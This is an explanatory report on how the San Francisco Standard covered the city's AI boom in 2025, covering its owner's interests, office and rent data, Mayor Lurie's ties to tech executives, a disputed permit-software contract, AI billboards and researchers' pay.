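# San Francisco's AI scene in 2025 as reported by the San Francisco Standard

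## What is the San Francisco Standard, and why was AI local news in 2025?

The San Francisco Standard is an online news outlet that covers San Francisco and the wider Bay Area. The venture capitalist Michael Moritz and Griffin Gaffney, now its chief executive, launched it in 2021. In 2025 its reporters covered artificial intelligence as a local story, writing about the industry in connection with City Hall, the property market, billboards, pay and protests. OpenAI and Anthropic, two AI labs (companies that train the most capable AI models), have their headquarters in San Francisco. OpenAI says it aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

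The outlet began as Here/Say Media, a project of the politically active nonprofit Civic Action Labs. Here/Say at first refused to name its donors, and some journalism ethicists objected. In March 2021 it disclosed that its money came from Crankstart, the family foundation of Moritz and his wife, Harriet Heyman. By August it had become a for-profit company with a $10 million investment from the couple, and in November it was renamed the San Francisco Standard.

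Moritz told the New York Times that he started the Standard because he "couldn't find out" what was happening in the Bay Area, according to TheWrap's *San Francisco Standard Buys Charter*. In mid-2025, a subscription cost $9 a month, and the newsroom and business side together had about 60 employees. Moritz also funds the Standard, and he said in an October 2024 profile by Mission Local, a rival local news site, that he would keep doing so for at least another "five or six years".

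On 30 June 2025 the Standard bought Charter, a publication about the future of work, and made Charter's chief executive, Kevin Delaney, its own editor-in-chief. Delaney had co-founded the business site Quartz and had been managing editor of the Wall Street Journal's website. Charter already wrote about AI in the workplace, so the purchase brought in an editor and ten staff who knew the subject. The Standard called the deal "a bet on the idea that San Francisco shapes the way the world works", according to MediaPost's *'The San Francisco Standard' Takes Over 'Charter'*. The Standard applied the same idea to its technology coverage in a job notice, *AI and Big Technology Reporter*, which listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity as companies "in our backyard" and asked for coverage of their effect on the city's politics, economy and environment.

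Rya Jetha covers AI and tech work for the Standard and was the guest on *AI Is Changing Tech Work*, an episode from the local public broadcaster KQED. Kevin V. Nguyen writes about AI and property. The Standard expanded the team in 2026, hiring Heather Kelly of the Washington Post as technology editor in April and Rachyl Jones of Semafor as a reporter in August. In October it hired Theo Baker as senior Silicon Valley reporter (Roush, 2026, *SF Standard hires Baker to cover Silicon Valley*).

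This report draws on three of the Standard's stories about AI money and property only through other publications. Fortune (2023) cited the Standard's count of early AI funding, which was more than $6.75 billion by January 2023. The Real Deal (2024), a property news outlet, cited the Standard's tally of AI office leases. A mortgage bankers' newsletter carried the opening lines of *The Next Darlings of San Francisco’s AI Real Estate Boom* (Nguyen, 2026), which is about robotics companies as the next wave of tenants.

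### The owner's interests

Moritz made his fortune at Sequoia Capital, a leading Silicon Valley venture firm, where he worked from 1986 to 2023 and backed Google, PayPal and YouTube. When he left, he turned to Sequoia Heritage, a $15 billion wealth fund he had helped set up, according to a letter to investors described by Businessworld. He is a senior adviser at the fund, which has since been renamed HRTG Partners. The venture firm Hustle Fund stresses that HRTG is separate from Sequoia Capital, so Moritz's formal tie to Sequoia Capital ended two years before the 2025 coverage. He still had reasons to want San Francisco to recover, including the high-rises he was developing there when Mission Local profiled him.

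He has also spent heavily on city politics. In the 2024 mayoral race, he backed Mark Farrell, who lost to Daniel Lurie, and gave $600,000 to a committee that Farrell controlled. Moritz and Lurie attended a press conference together in May 2025. Mission Local (2026) found that by April 2026 Moritz had pledged $2 million to Lurie's campaign to give the mayor's office more power. The Standard thus covered Lurie's first year in office while its owner was shifting from opposing him to supporting him.

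No one appears to have shown that any of this changed what the Standard published about AI. The best evidence on its independence concerns city politics and dates from 2024. Standard employees told Mission Local that they had never felt their editorial independence "directly circumscribed", and Moritz told staff at meetings that they could report on his activities. The Standard's coverage gives these accounts some support. It reported thoroughly on an embarrassing drafting error in a ballot measure from TogetherSF, the political group Moritz funded, and its coverage of Farrell was not deferential.

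There is also evidence on the other side. In October 2024 Crankstart gave the Standard exclusive access to a report on homelessness that reflected poorly on the sitting mayor, London Breed, and Moritz hoped Farrell would take it up. Underscore SF's *Billionaire-Founded SF Publication Sees Yet Another Editor-in-Chief Step Into Role* criticized an opinion piece friendly to a city supervisor whom TogetherSF had endorsed. One exclusive and one opinion piece do not establish a pattern. But staff testimony would not reveal subtler influence, such as influence on which stories editors think are worth a week of a reporter's time.

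The newsroom's use of AI raises a separate conflict of interest. In February 2026 the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local journalism, gave the Standard $150,000 to build AI products. The grant came through a programme that Lenfest runs with OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going ‘AI-native’*. The Standard had already used AI to make illustrations and to build a chatbot for searching the city charter. With the grant it built a subscriber app, released in April, in which AI writes each reader a briefing based on their interests, location and reading habits. OpenAI then featured the project on its training site in *How The San Francisco Standard is building an AI-first local news experience* (2026). The article is promotional, though it does say that the newsroom tests several companies' models and that human editors review readers'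 tips before the system uses them. The grant came too late to have paid for any of the 2025 coverage, so it matters more for what the Standard has written about OpenAI since.

In a September 2026 lawsuit, a former director of growth accuses the Standard and Gaffney of gender discrimination and harassment, Pho (2026) reported in *San Francisco Standard and its CEO sued for gender discrimination, harassment*. The allegations concern the workplace and have no bearing on the question here.

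### From doom loop to AI capital

In the early 2020s, San Francisco was a national example of urban decline. During the pandemic it lost more of its population than any other city and saw the largest fall in rents, according to Ted Egan, the city's chief economist. Commentators warned of a "doom loop", a cycle in which empty offices reduce tax revenue and services, driving out more businesses and residents. In 2023, business leaders put $4 million into an advertising campaign to repair the city's image. Egan agreed that the slump was real but never fully accepted that it would feed on itself, a position summarized in the headline of his August 2024 interview, The Real Deal's *San Francisco chief economist sees “doom,” but not the “loop”* (2024).

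AI gave City Hall a better story to tell about San Francisco. In the summer of 2023, Breed declared the city "the AI capital of the world". Lurie continued the theme after he took office in January 2025, and his office's press release *Mayor Lurie Announces HumanX AI Conference Coming To San Francisco* called the city a "Global Hub".

AI companies clustered outside the areas with the emptiest offices. In early 2023 the fashionable area was Hayes Valley, a residential district west of City Hall that became known as "Cerebral Valley". Founders lived and worked there in shared "hacker houses". OpenAI leased 486,000 square feet in Mission Bay, a former biotech district on the eastern waterfront, and startups followed to be near it. By August 2025 so many companies with "AI" in their names had gathered around the Mission District that the area was nicknamed "The Arena", a name that *San Francisco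 is the new Silicon Valley* (Donnelly, 2025) took from the New York Times. Another cluster formed among the old brick buildings of Jackson Square, near the financial district.

Anthropic, the large exception, subleased more than 230,000 square feet from the software company Slack at Foundry Square, in South of Market, and leased another 100,000 across the street in September 2025, according to The Real Deal's *AI companies driving SF office demand* (2025). South of Market had been the centre of the previous tech boom. More than 40 per cent of its office space was empty while Jackson Square recovered, according to The Real Deal's *Forget the glass towers*.

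Venture capital is the strongest evidence for Breed's title. Companies with headquarters in San Francisco took 60 per cent of all US venture investment in AI from 2023 to 2025, according to Egan's (2026) talk slides, *AI’s Role in San Francisco’s Economic Recovery*. The dollar total is much less certain. Egan told a panel in April 2026 that the city's AI companies had raised close to $190 billion in 2025. A month later, Mission Local (2026) reported that venture investment in all San Francisco companies was $57 billion in 2025, citing the Silicon Valley Institute for Regional Studies. The smaller figure covers the wider category, so the two cannot be based on the same deals. Single rounds are now large enough to explain part of the gap (Anthropic raised $13 billion in one round in 2025), but neither figure is strong evidence on its own.

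Silicon Valley, an hour to the south, is a serious rival to San Francisco for offices. It accounted for more than half of the Bay Area's demand for AI office space in 2023, and it had more AI firms looking for space than San Francisco did, according to figures in The Real Deal's *Silicon Valley Vies With SF as “AI Capital of the World”* (2024). Two years later the Bay Area had 14 of the country's 100 largest office leases, with eight in Silicon Valley and four in San Francisco, though these counts include tech companies of every kind. The makers of AI chips, such as Nvidia, are also outside the city. San Francisco's claim to be the AI capital is best read as a claim about the labs, the startups and the money behind them.

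### An odd boom

AI companies occupied 4.8 million square feet in San Francisco in 2024, up from 2.6 million in 2022, according to figures from the property firm JLL published in the Los Angeles Times (2025). In August 2024, the Standard counted 1.7 million square feet leased by AI companies since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, which is roughly in line with the increase in JLL's figures.

San Francisco lost a net 7.5 million square feet of occupied office space from 2023 to 2025, as leases from earlier booms ran out. If AI firms added more than 2 million square feet over roughly the same period, other tenants must have vacated close to 10 million. The Real Deal (2025) reported that more than 34 per cent of the city's office space was still vacant in October 2025, even though tenants had by then leased more than they gave up for four quarters running.

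At the April 2026 panel, which Mission Local (2026) hosted and reported on, Egan said that the two earlier booms had brought money, jobs and full offices together. The AI boom brought more money than either, but jobs and office occupancy fell. His slides from August compare the three booms.

| | 1997–2000 | 2011–13 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area venture capital (billions of 2025 dollars) | about 130 | about 65 | 405.5 |
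| Change in San Francisco tech jobs | +17,175 | +19,800 | −17,900 |
| Change in all San Francisco jobs | +42,300 | +87,100 | −46,900 |

Both sources show San Francisco losing tech jobs, but the size of the loss is somewhat uncertain. Mission Local's account of the panel says the city lost more than 30,000 tech jobs in three years, nearly all of its total job losses. In Egan's later slides, tech makes up less than two-fifths of the total. The slides' figure is better because they are Egan's own document and define tech by a fixed list of industry codes.

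Part of Egan's explanation is that AI companies are leaner than older tech firms and spend more of their money on capital than on staff. The rest of the city's tech sector also shrank, "likely because of the effect of AI, among other reasons". That is a judgement, and his slides do not separate the effect of AI from that of the layoffs and remote work that followed the pandemic. Tech companies based in San Francisco also paid a smaller share of their payroll in the city, down from 44 per cent in 2021 to 11 per cent in 2024 according to business tax filings, so investment in a San Francisco company had become a much weaker sign of jobs there.

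Rents still rose. "Why is the apartment market so hot when the labor market is so cold?" Egan asked the panel. He suggested that tech workers were moving back from places like Miami and Austin even without jobs waiting in San Francisco. He also said that the population was growing again, though Mission Local's account gives no figure. The average asking rent for a one-bedroom apartment rose more than 7 per cent in four months, from $3,117 in December 2025 to $3,356 in April 2026. The city controller's office, where Egan works, had called rent growth a "bright spot" in at least three reports over the previous year because higher rents encourage developers to build. But the increases were unwelcome for tenants, who make up close to two-thirds of San Franciscans.

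The odd boom has since become more ordinary. Egan's August slides show both office leasing and tech employment growing again. The property firm CBRE put office vacancy at 29.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, down from 34.7 per cent a year earlier, according to The Real Deal's *SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand* (2026). Property firms measure vacancy differently, so only figures from the same firm are safe to compare. AI companies held a tenth of the city's office space by August, according to a count reported in Allwork.Space's *AI Companies Now Account For 10% Of San Francisco’s Office Space* (2026). Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, and now has nearly a million square feet in the financial district, according to Kaufman's *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (2026).

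Egan says AI's effect has so far shown up mainly in housing, because demand rose quickly in a city that builds slowly. On 10 September 2026 Lurie declared a "rent emergency", a largely symbolic step, and said that median rents had risen about 26 per cent in a year, faster than anywhere else in the country. SmarterArticles' *The Value of Your Absence* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public, so most of their employees' wealth had not yet reached the housing market. Anthropic's shares began trading that November.

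## How close was Mayor Lurie's City Hall to the AI industry?

Daniel Lurie, who declared the rent emergency, had never held elected office before he became mayor on 8 January 2025. He is an heir to the Levi Strauss clothing fortune and founded Tipping Point Community, an anti-poverty nonprofit. He ran as an outsider and put $8.6 million of his own money into the campaign, according to the local news site SFist (2024).

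AI executives, especially Sam Altman of OpenAI, had access to Lurie from before he took office. There is much less evidence that he did their companies favours. The two cases his critics cite most often, a software contract and a gift to the police, involve tech donors outside the AI industry.

### The transition team

On 18 November 2024 Lurie named a transition team of seven co-chairs and three advisers. Altman was one of the co-chairs, alongside a former fire chief, the chair of the local Democratic Party and a former mayor of Stockton. Mission Local (2024) reported that their job was to help Lurie plan his first 100 days, fill senior posts and get to know the city's agencies. Lurie did not give the co-chairs specific roles, but he said in an interview that he would work with Altman to bring AI into city government.

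The choice was awkward because OpenAI was lobbying City Hall for tax breaks. KQED's *SF’s Next Mayor Wants the City to Lean Into AI* (2024) credits the Standard with first reporting the lobbying. Mayor Breed had already rejected such efforts, and Lurie told KQED that he had "never" spoken to Altman about tax breaks. Jim Ross, a political consultant, said that the city's tech companies had been looking for them for 15 years. KQED did not say which taxes OpenAI wanted cut, or by how much. OpenAI does not appear to have received a tax break.

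In the same interview, Lurie said, "We are the home of AI, and we should lean into it." He wanted guardrails on the technology but did not think they were "the job of the mayor of San Francisco", and said the city needed national and international help with them. He was partly describing the limits of his office, since a mayor has little power over how an AI lab trains or releases its models. His position also let him promote the industry without taking a side on how to regulate it.

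Altman's seat on the team probably mattered less than the headlines suggested. Ross called mayoral transitions "largely symbolic", and the progressive news site 48 Hills described most of the roles as honorary. In 48 Hills' *Lurie’s transition team*, Tim Redmond was more struck by the absence of Moritz, the investors Ron Conway and Garry Tan, and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. The big tech donors had mostly backed Lurie's opponents. Redmond expected some of them to gain access to the administration eventually, and some did.

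Ned Segal's appointment had more lasting consequences. Segal, a former chief financial officer of Twitter, became Lurie's policy chief for housing and economic development. He came from tech but not from AI, and he already had close ties to Lurie. He had co-chaired Lurie's mayoral campaign, sat on Tipping Point's board and led its fundraising, which brought in nearly $50 million a year.

### Chief executives and the mayor

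Once in office, Lurie personally courted business leaders. "I'm calling entrepreneurs and saying, 'How can we keep you here?'" he said in the Washington Examiner's *San Francisco courts AI, retailers in effort to revitalize city*. In March 2025 he toured OpenAI's new headquarters in Mission Bay with its chief commercial officer, and in November he introduced Altman at a theatre event. All Global News' *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Appeals to Tech CEOs*, a less reliable source, reports that he also asked Altman to publicize OpenAI's support for the arts in the city.

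In early 2025 the Standard revealed two new groups through which executives could help run the city, according to Gizmodo's *San Francisco Is Getting Its Own Council of Tech Oligarchs*. Both had worked in secret for weeks, coordinating closely with the mayor's office.

One was the Partnership for San Francisco, a private council that the Standard said would "present the mayor with CEO-level views on policy". Its member companies fund it through dues. Katherine August-deWilde, a former president of First Republic Bank, runs it. Her co-chairs are Laurene Powell Jobs, the founder of Emerson Collective, and Ruth Porat, the president of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Members include Altman, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce, the former Apple designer Jony Ive and, according to the property newsletter CRE Daily, Larsen. KQED's *Lurie Taps City Elite to Fund San Francisco's Comeback*,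 citing the San Francisco Examiner, reported that the idea came from Lurie. The Partnership has no vote, but its members can give the mayor their views directly, including on matters that affect their own companies.

Moritz is a member too, according to the Phoenix Project, an advocacy group that opposes wealthy donors' influence on Lurie. If so, the Standard exposed a group that its own owner belonged to or later joined, which is some evidence of the newsroom's independence.

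The other group, the San Francisco Downtown Development Corporation, is a nonprofit that raises private money for the city centre. David Stiepleman of the investment firm Sixth Street leads it with Sam Cobbs, the chief executive of Tipping Point. The founding board included Larsen, former eBay chief executive Meg Whitman and the president of a local union. In December 2025 the corporation announced more than $60 million in gifts and pledges. The nearly 50 donors included OpenAI, Google, Salesforce, Amazon and several property developers, The Real Deal (2025) reported.

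These donors can influence which streets and public spaces get money first. The corporation pays for improvements such as lighting and security cameras. The city accepted $14.5 million from it to renovate Powell Street, near Union Square, according to *Mayor Lurie Signs Legislation Advancing $14.5 Million Grant For Powell Street Renovation*, from the San Francisco Mayor's Office. OpenAI had less to gain directly than the developers did, because its main offices are some way from those streets.

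Sean McMorris of California Common Cause, a nonpartisan group that campaigns for open government, worried more about donors gaining goodwill than about any single project. He told KQED that the cause was worthy but that "it raises the issue of purchasing influence". San Francisco voters made it harder for officials to ask for private donations in 2022, after a corruption scandal sent the city's former public works director to prison. Lurie planned to seek a waiver from those rules to raise money for the corporation, according to KQED's *Billionaire-Backed Nonprofit to Fund San Francisco’s Downtown Recovery Projects*. He also raised more than $37 million in private money for a separate homelessness fund.

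### AI in city offices

In mid-July 2025 Lurie gave nearly 30,000 city employees access to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an AI assistant that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Staff could use it to draft reports, summarize documents and analyse data. The city's existing Microsoft licence covered the tool, so the city paid nothing extra, according to *Mayor Lurie Brings AI Technology to San Francisco Government*, from the San Francisco Mayor's Office.

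The rollout gave nurses, social workers and clerks access to OpenAI's technology, but it is weak evidence of a favour to OpenAI. The city's agreement was with Microsoft, and the announcement mentions OpenAI only as the maker of the model. The groundwork also began under Breed, when the city started training staff in September 2024. More than 2,000 staff tested AI tools in a six-month pilot and reported saving "up to five hours per week", which is a maximum, not an average.

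The city's AI guidelines for staff, updated on 8 July 2025, make employees responsible for anything they use or share, however they produced it. A separate law, the AI Transparency Ordinance, requires departments to disclose the AI tools they use, along with the risks and safeguards. The city's chief information officer was due to start publishing these inventories online on 18 July. Departments fill them in themselves, so the completeness of the public record depends on what they report.

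Some pressure for faster adoption came from outside the mayor's office. In June 2025 the civil grand jury, a panel of residents that investigates local government, criticized City Hall for focusing too much on guardrails and too little on encouraging staff to use AI thoughtfully.

The Standard also found a less formal use of AI near the top of City Hall. That August, Greschler reported in *Power Play*, the outlet's politics newsletter, that records showed Han Zou, Lurie's communications director, had often used ChatGPT. Zou asked it what it would take to turn Alcatraz back into a prison, as President Trump had proposed, and whether the city charter protected streetcar lines. Zou also used it to draft hostile questions about Lurie's plan to allow denser housing, so that the mayor's office could prepare answers. In response, a spokesman for the mayor pointed to the city's guidelines, which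 tell staff to check a chatbot's output and avoid fake images. The logs were undated and the city had heavily redacted them, so it is unclear how far the answers shaped policy. The unredacted parts look like ordinary research and preparation for the press.

### Calling off the federal deployment

The executives' access was clearest in October 2025, when Trump spent a week threatening to send the National Guard to San Francisco. Hundreds of federal agents gathered at a Coast Guard base across the bay for an immigration operation. On 23 October Trump announced that he had called it off. He said that friends in the area, including Benioff and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken to him, and that Lurie had asked "very nicely" for a chance.

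Lurie had helped to organize those appeals. Four anonymous sources told the New York Times that he and his aides had "power-mapped" tech leaders to work out who could reach Trump directly, the San Francisco Public Press reported. The map included Altman, Benioff, Huang and Conway. Trump did not name Altman, and the account does not establish what, if anything, Altman said to him.

A few executives who helped remove the threat of a Guard deployment had earlier helped make it more credible. Benioff had publicly urged Trump to send the Guard earlier that month, and had since apologized. Conway had also supported federal intervention before lobbying privately against it, according to the Times.

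In this case the executives did the mayor a favour. Lurie said that Trump "asked me for nothing", and there is no evidence that the executives asked Lurie for anything either. The Public Press requested notes, briefing papers and messages about Lurie's call with Trump, which might settle the matter. The mayor's office released a one-page schedule showing a 25-minute call on the evening of 22 October and withheld the rest, citing attorney-client privilege.

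### OpenGov and the police gift

The critics' broader charge is that Lurie's donors get public decisions in return for their money. The Phoenix Project makes the case most fully in *Mayor Daniel Lurie’s Tangled Web* (2026). Its main examples are the OpenGov contract and Larsen's funding of the police. It estimates that August-deWilde and her husband have given about $15 million to Lurie's initiatives, and Moritz and his foundation $13 million, and it lists Altman among the eight top donors. Its total of "more than $33 million" is hard to reconcile with the $60 million that the downtown corporation announced, though some of the $60 million was only pledged.

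On 15 October 2025, Gabriel Greschler and Josh Koehn of the Standard broke the story that Segal had awarded a $5.9 million contract for new permit software to OpenGov, a company that sells software to local governments, although staff preferred a cheaper rival called Clariti. Mission Local (2025) followed up the same day, reporting that staff had given Clariti an average score of 4.42 out of 5 and OpenGov 2.88, and had written that OpenGov's product had "gaps so significant" that it "shouldn't be considered".

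OpenGov also had ties to Lurie. August-deWilde, who runs the Partnership, was on OpenGov's advisory board. She and her husband had given $60,000 to a committee supporting Lurie's campaign and $100,000 to his inauguration. OpenGov's chief executive and one of its founders were major donors to Tipping Point.

Segal defended the choice at a staff meeting that day, saying leaders sometimes use criteria other than those behind the scores. He said he first met OpenGov's team only after the city had narrowed the field to a few companies. GrowSF, an advocacy group, argued in *PermitSF Contract* (2025) that OpenGov had a much longer record than Clariti, with more than 2,000 government agencies as clients.

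Supervisor Jackie Fielder, one of the few members of the city's legislature to oppose Lurie's projects openly, asked for an official review. The San Francisco Budget and Legislative Analyst's *OpenGov Procurement* (2026) found that the city had broken no rule and found no evidence of impropriety. But the analyst's office had "less assurance" that none had occurred, because the mayor's office had skipped competitive bidding and the safeguards that come with it.

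The city avoided bidding through a waiver for software that only one company can license. Most software companies are the only ones that license their own products, so many could qualify. In the 2024–25 financial year, the average waiver for new software was worth about $741,000, roughly an eighth of the OpenGov contract. The mayor's office said it had no time for bidding, which can take six months to a year. Lurie had set that time limit himself in February 2025, when he ordered the first phase of the new system within a year.

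The review also weakens some of the original story's evidence. Staff who tested the products scored them in different ways, so the averages are hard to compare. City employees estimated Clariti's price themselves, while OpenGov submitted its own proposal, so it is uncertain how much cheaper Clariti would have been. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *SF Mayor’s Lieutenant Steered Contract to Firm With Ties to Daniel Lurie*, a summary of the Standard's article, describes Segal as acting "unilaterally", but the analyst found that five people took part in the final selection. The main finding, that City Hall overrode its own staff to hire a company with ties to the mayor, still stands.

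The software has also been late. Mission Local found that by September 2026 only eight of the 15 permit types due that March were fully available, and that some staff were running the old system alongside the new one. Lurie's allies still proposed extending the contract to 2031 for another $33 million. Liz Watty, who leads the permit programme, said that stopping would mean unwinding the permits already online, and that applications for some of them had risen sharply.

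The police gift is easier to document because the city announced it. In June 2025 Larsen's company, Ripple, and a nonprofit he had founded offered $9.4 million to the police department's Real Time Investigation Center, which uses cameras, drones and licence-plate readers to follow crimes in progress. Mission Local (2025) reported that the money would buy equipment, including 12 drones, and cover a sublease on offices that Ripple no longer used. One police commissioner said he thought it was "by far the largest one-time donation" the commission had considered. The commission approved another $3 million from the nonprofit in July 2026, according to 48 Hills' *Billionaire Chris Larsen gifts more millions to SF’s growing surveillance state*.

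The Phoenix Project says that the city "handed over control" of police surveillance to Larsen, but that goes beyond the evidence, since police officers and staff still run the centre. Larsen did help decide what the police could afford, and a donor who pays for drones has more say over public priorities than a resident who would prefer something else. Moritz's foundation, Crankstart, also helped pay for the centre.

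Lurie's answer to such criticism, as he told Fortune (2026), is that San Francisco had taken its business community for granted and people had fled. He pointed to the seven-day workweeks at Anthropic and OpenAI as a sign that energy was returning. This is a reasonable case for courting companies, especially when the city had a deficit of nearly $1 billion, but it does not address whether donors should get contracts without competitive bidding.

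### Friction in 2026

Some of the same donors have since funded Lurie's measures to expand his powers by changing the city charter. The measures had raised $11 million by late September 2026, more than all the others on the November ballot combined, according to Waldron (2026), in *Mayor Lurie’s charter measures raise stunning $11M, more than all others combined*. Larsen and his wife had each given $1 million.

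The AI labs have been hiring people who know local politics. Pho (2026), in *Ex-Manny Yekutiel spokesman now works at Anthropic*, counted at least six people from San Francisco with that experience who had joined Anthropic or OpenAI, including a failed candidate for supervisor and a former assistant district attorney. These hires give the labs contacts in city politics that do not depend on the mayor.

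The Board of Supervisors may be harder to win over. Maxwell (2026) reported in *SF Leaders Consider Restricting AI Labs In Industrial Districts* that Fielder proposed restricting AI labs in the city's protected industrial zones after Anthropic leased a warehouse in the Mission District. Supervisors scheduled a hearing for 7 December 2026 on whether the labs would displace other businesses and cost the area jobs.

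## Why did AI billboards multiply, and how high did researchers' pay go?

In October 2024 a San Francisco startup called Artisan began putting up ads that read "Stop hiring humans". Artisan sells Ava, an AI sales agent that finds potential customers, emails them and books meetings. The first posters and a billboard on Highway 101 near the airport got little attention, according to Il Foglio's *Three billboards outside San Francisco, California* (2026). Artisan then bought space on 50 bus shelters in the city centre and added slogans such as "Artisans Won't Complain About Work-Life Balance". The campaign later spread to Times Square and Manhattan bus stops and drew death threats, according to IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities*.

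Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, Artisan's chief executive, told the Standard in April 2025 that the ads were ragebait, meant to make people angry enough to talk about the company online. KQED credited that interview when it covered the city's AI ads in March 2026. Carmichael-Jack had disowned the slogan before he spoke to the Standard, telling the San Francisco Chronicle, "I actually don't think people should stop hiring humans", according to Futurism.

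Artisan spent $2 million on the billboards in San Francisco and New York, according to *Why we put "stop hiring humans" on billboards* (Carmichael-Jack, 2026). Artisan also says the campaign brought in more than $2 million in new annual revenue, a figure that appears in IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Campaign Returns to San Francisco*. If both of the company's figures are right, a year of the new revenue roughly covered the cost of the ads, not counting the cost of serving the customers.

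In April 2026 a plane towed the slogan over San Francisco. By then Artisan had softened some of its billboards with footnotes such as "*For Work They Hate". It retired the slogan in August and said it was hiring its first human for the junior sales job that Ava partly automates. In an essay published long after the billboards had made the company well known, Carmichael-Jack argues that the slogan was about tedious work such as mass emailing, and that cold calling is still a job for people. He also says that every customer he has watched had more people in sales and marketing a year after adopting Ava, but he gives no numbers.

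### A nearly fixed number of billboards

Artisan's success may have encouraged imitators, but AI ads spread more widely because startups with a lot of venture capital were competing for a supply of billboards that could hardly grow.

In March 2002 San Francisco voters passed Proposition G, which banned new "general advertising signs", or signs for things sold somewhere other than the sign's location. The city then had an estimated 1,500 billboards, according to SPUR's *Proposition G* (2002), a voter guide from an urban policy group that had helped with the measure. The ban, now Section 611 of the Planning Code, exempts signs on vehicles and in the public right-of-way and lets owners relocate existing legal signs, according to SF Planning's *General Advertising Sign Program*. A 2009 ballot measure limited the right-of-way exemption by barring the city from allowing more ads on bus shelters,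 kiosks and benches than its contracts permitted at the start of 2008.

AI billboards therefore multiplied mostly by replacing other companies' ads. The figure of 1,500 billboard spaces, which Il Foglio gives as current, is an estimate from 2002. The number may well be lower now, because the city has had a programme to remove illegal signs since 2006.

Revenue from renting billboards in the city grew by about 30 per cent between 2023 and 2025, according to Outfront Media data in *Do you understand this billboard?* (2026), an NPR story published by Michigan Public. Advertisers told NPR they were waiting many months for the best sites. Because so few new signs are allowed, most of the growth probably came from higher prices and fewer empty spaces. Outfront sells billboard space, so it benefits if space seems scarce, but the long waits support its account.

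*Demand from AI, tech, and finance companies drives billboard ad prices up*, Harrison-Caldwell's August 2026 story in the Standard, called the ads "the physical manifestation of the AI boom". The most prominent sites on Highway 101 cost $200,000 to $250,000 a month, and other desirable ones cost $50,000 to $100,000, according to invidis' summary of the story, *OoH: AI Boom Sends San Francisco Billboard Prices Soaring* (2026). At the top rate, Artisan's $2 million budget would rent one billboard for eight months. Advertisers on the corridor included WorkOS, Nebius and Lambda, which sell software tools or computing power to other businesses.

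The increase is less dramatic over the long run. Eric Perko, who runs the advertising firm Apollo Partners, told the Standard that premium prices on the highway were 20 to 30 per cent higher than before the pandemic. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2019 and 2025. Unless Perko had adjusted for inflation, the best sites cost little more in real terms than in 2019, and much of the recent rise is a recovery from the pandemic slump. The city's ban cannot explain all of the pressure on prices, because the airport is in San Mateo County and part of the highway corridor is also outside San Francisco. Perko expects demand to cool eventually.

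### Ads for a small audience

Many of the ads make no sense to most people who pass them. NPR's examples include "Agents don't work without evals", which refers to tests of how well AI software does its job. Another, "Own Your Nines", is from Baseten, a startup that helps other companies run AI models, and refers to the nines in a reliability figure such as 99.99 per cent. Baseten's head of marketing, Mike Bilodeau, told NPR, "We're selling to engineers," and said they know exactly what the slogan means.

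Billboards can make sense for AI startups in San Francisco because the city has an unusual concentration of engineers and of people who might fund or join a startup. Michelle Garrett, a marketing consultant, told NPR that billboards make young companies "look like they're big and successful". Gazetteer SF's *So funny we forgot to laugh* argues more cynically that the ads exist to bait the press and social media, and to show investors that a company knows how to generate hype. That description fits Artisan's campaign well, but it fits Baseten's slogans less well because an engineer could plausibly see one and look up the product.

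The strategy annoys many other people. Karen Anne Wallach, a marketing professor at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, told NPR that exclusive language strengthens ties with insiders but that outsiders tend to remember the slight. Angélica Castro, a community health worker, told KQED that the billboards "make you feel like you're some sort of problem for being a human". David McGrane, an advertising professor at the University of San Francisco, said his students, who were about to look for jobs, were "enraged". KQED's interviews suggest that the ads angered the public, although Il Foglio claims that Artisan's ads outraged other tech companies instead.

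Other companies saw an opportunity and ran their own ads. Abby Connect, a virtual receptionist service from Las Vegas, put "Humanity: Stop firing humans" on bus shelters across the city. The ads promoted a new AI product that takes over some of the administrative work of its human receptionists, who still take the complicated calls. Nooks, which sells software for salespeople, put up a pair of highway billboards that read "AI won't take your job" and "But someone using Nooks will!" In July 2026 the software company Notion put up posters with only the words "AI Dread?" and a phone number that played supportive recorded messages.

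These campaigns responded to a widespread fear. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025, 71 per cent worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The ads used reassurance about jobs to sell products, and contained even less about the technology's safety. Fast Company's *What San Francisco’s AI billboards say about the state of the industry* (2026), a survey of the city's ads, found real products and "real swagger" but little about safety or job losses. Such omissions are normal in advertising, especially when the advertiser sells sales software, but they meant that the most visible public account of AI in San Francisco left out risks that the heads of the largest AI labs discuss openly.

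In autumn 2025 a fake company called Replacement.AI satirised some of those risks on billboards in the Castro neighbourhood, on Lombard Street and in Times Square. One advertised a children's product called HUMBERT, after the abuser who narrates *Lolita*, with the claim that AI "does your daughter's homework" and "romances her". The company's website carried the line "Humans no longer necessary" next to a real quotation from Altman, who had joked that AI would probably end the world but would produce great companies first. SFist (2025) dated the company's first social media posts to 25 September and the Castro billboards to mid-October, and did not know who was behind them. The website directed visitors to a form for writing to their representatives about unsafe AI development, and some people took the satire for a real product, according to Gazetteer SF.

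The mockery continued in October 2026, when a parody punk band and another local social media account put up profane posters attacking the AI ads and billionaires' influence on city politics (Maxwell, 2026, *San Francisco Artists Fight AI Ad Blitz With Profane Guerrilla Posters*).

### The contest for researchers

The billboards were partly a way to recruit engineers. Companies competed directly for the most sought-after researchers, at far greater cost. Accepted pay packages reportedly reached $250 million over four years, but that was exceptional even among top researchers. The best-known figures came from national and international outlets, not from the Standard.

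Pay in AI had been rising for more than a decade. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the British lab DeepMind had staffing costs of around $345,000 per employee when Google bought it in 2014. Top pay in AI reached $500,000 by 2017 and rose to more than $700,000 around 2023, after ChatGPT's release. By spring 2025, Google DeepMind was offering top researchers $20 million a year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Google, xAI battle for superstar AI talent, shelling out millions*.

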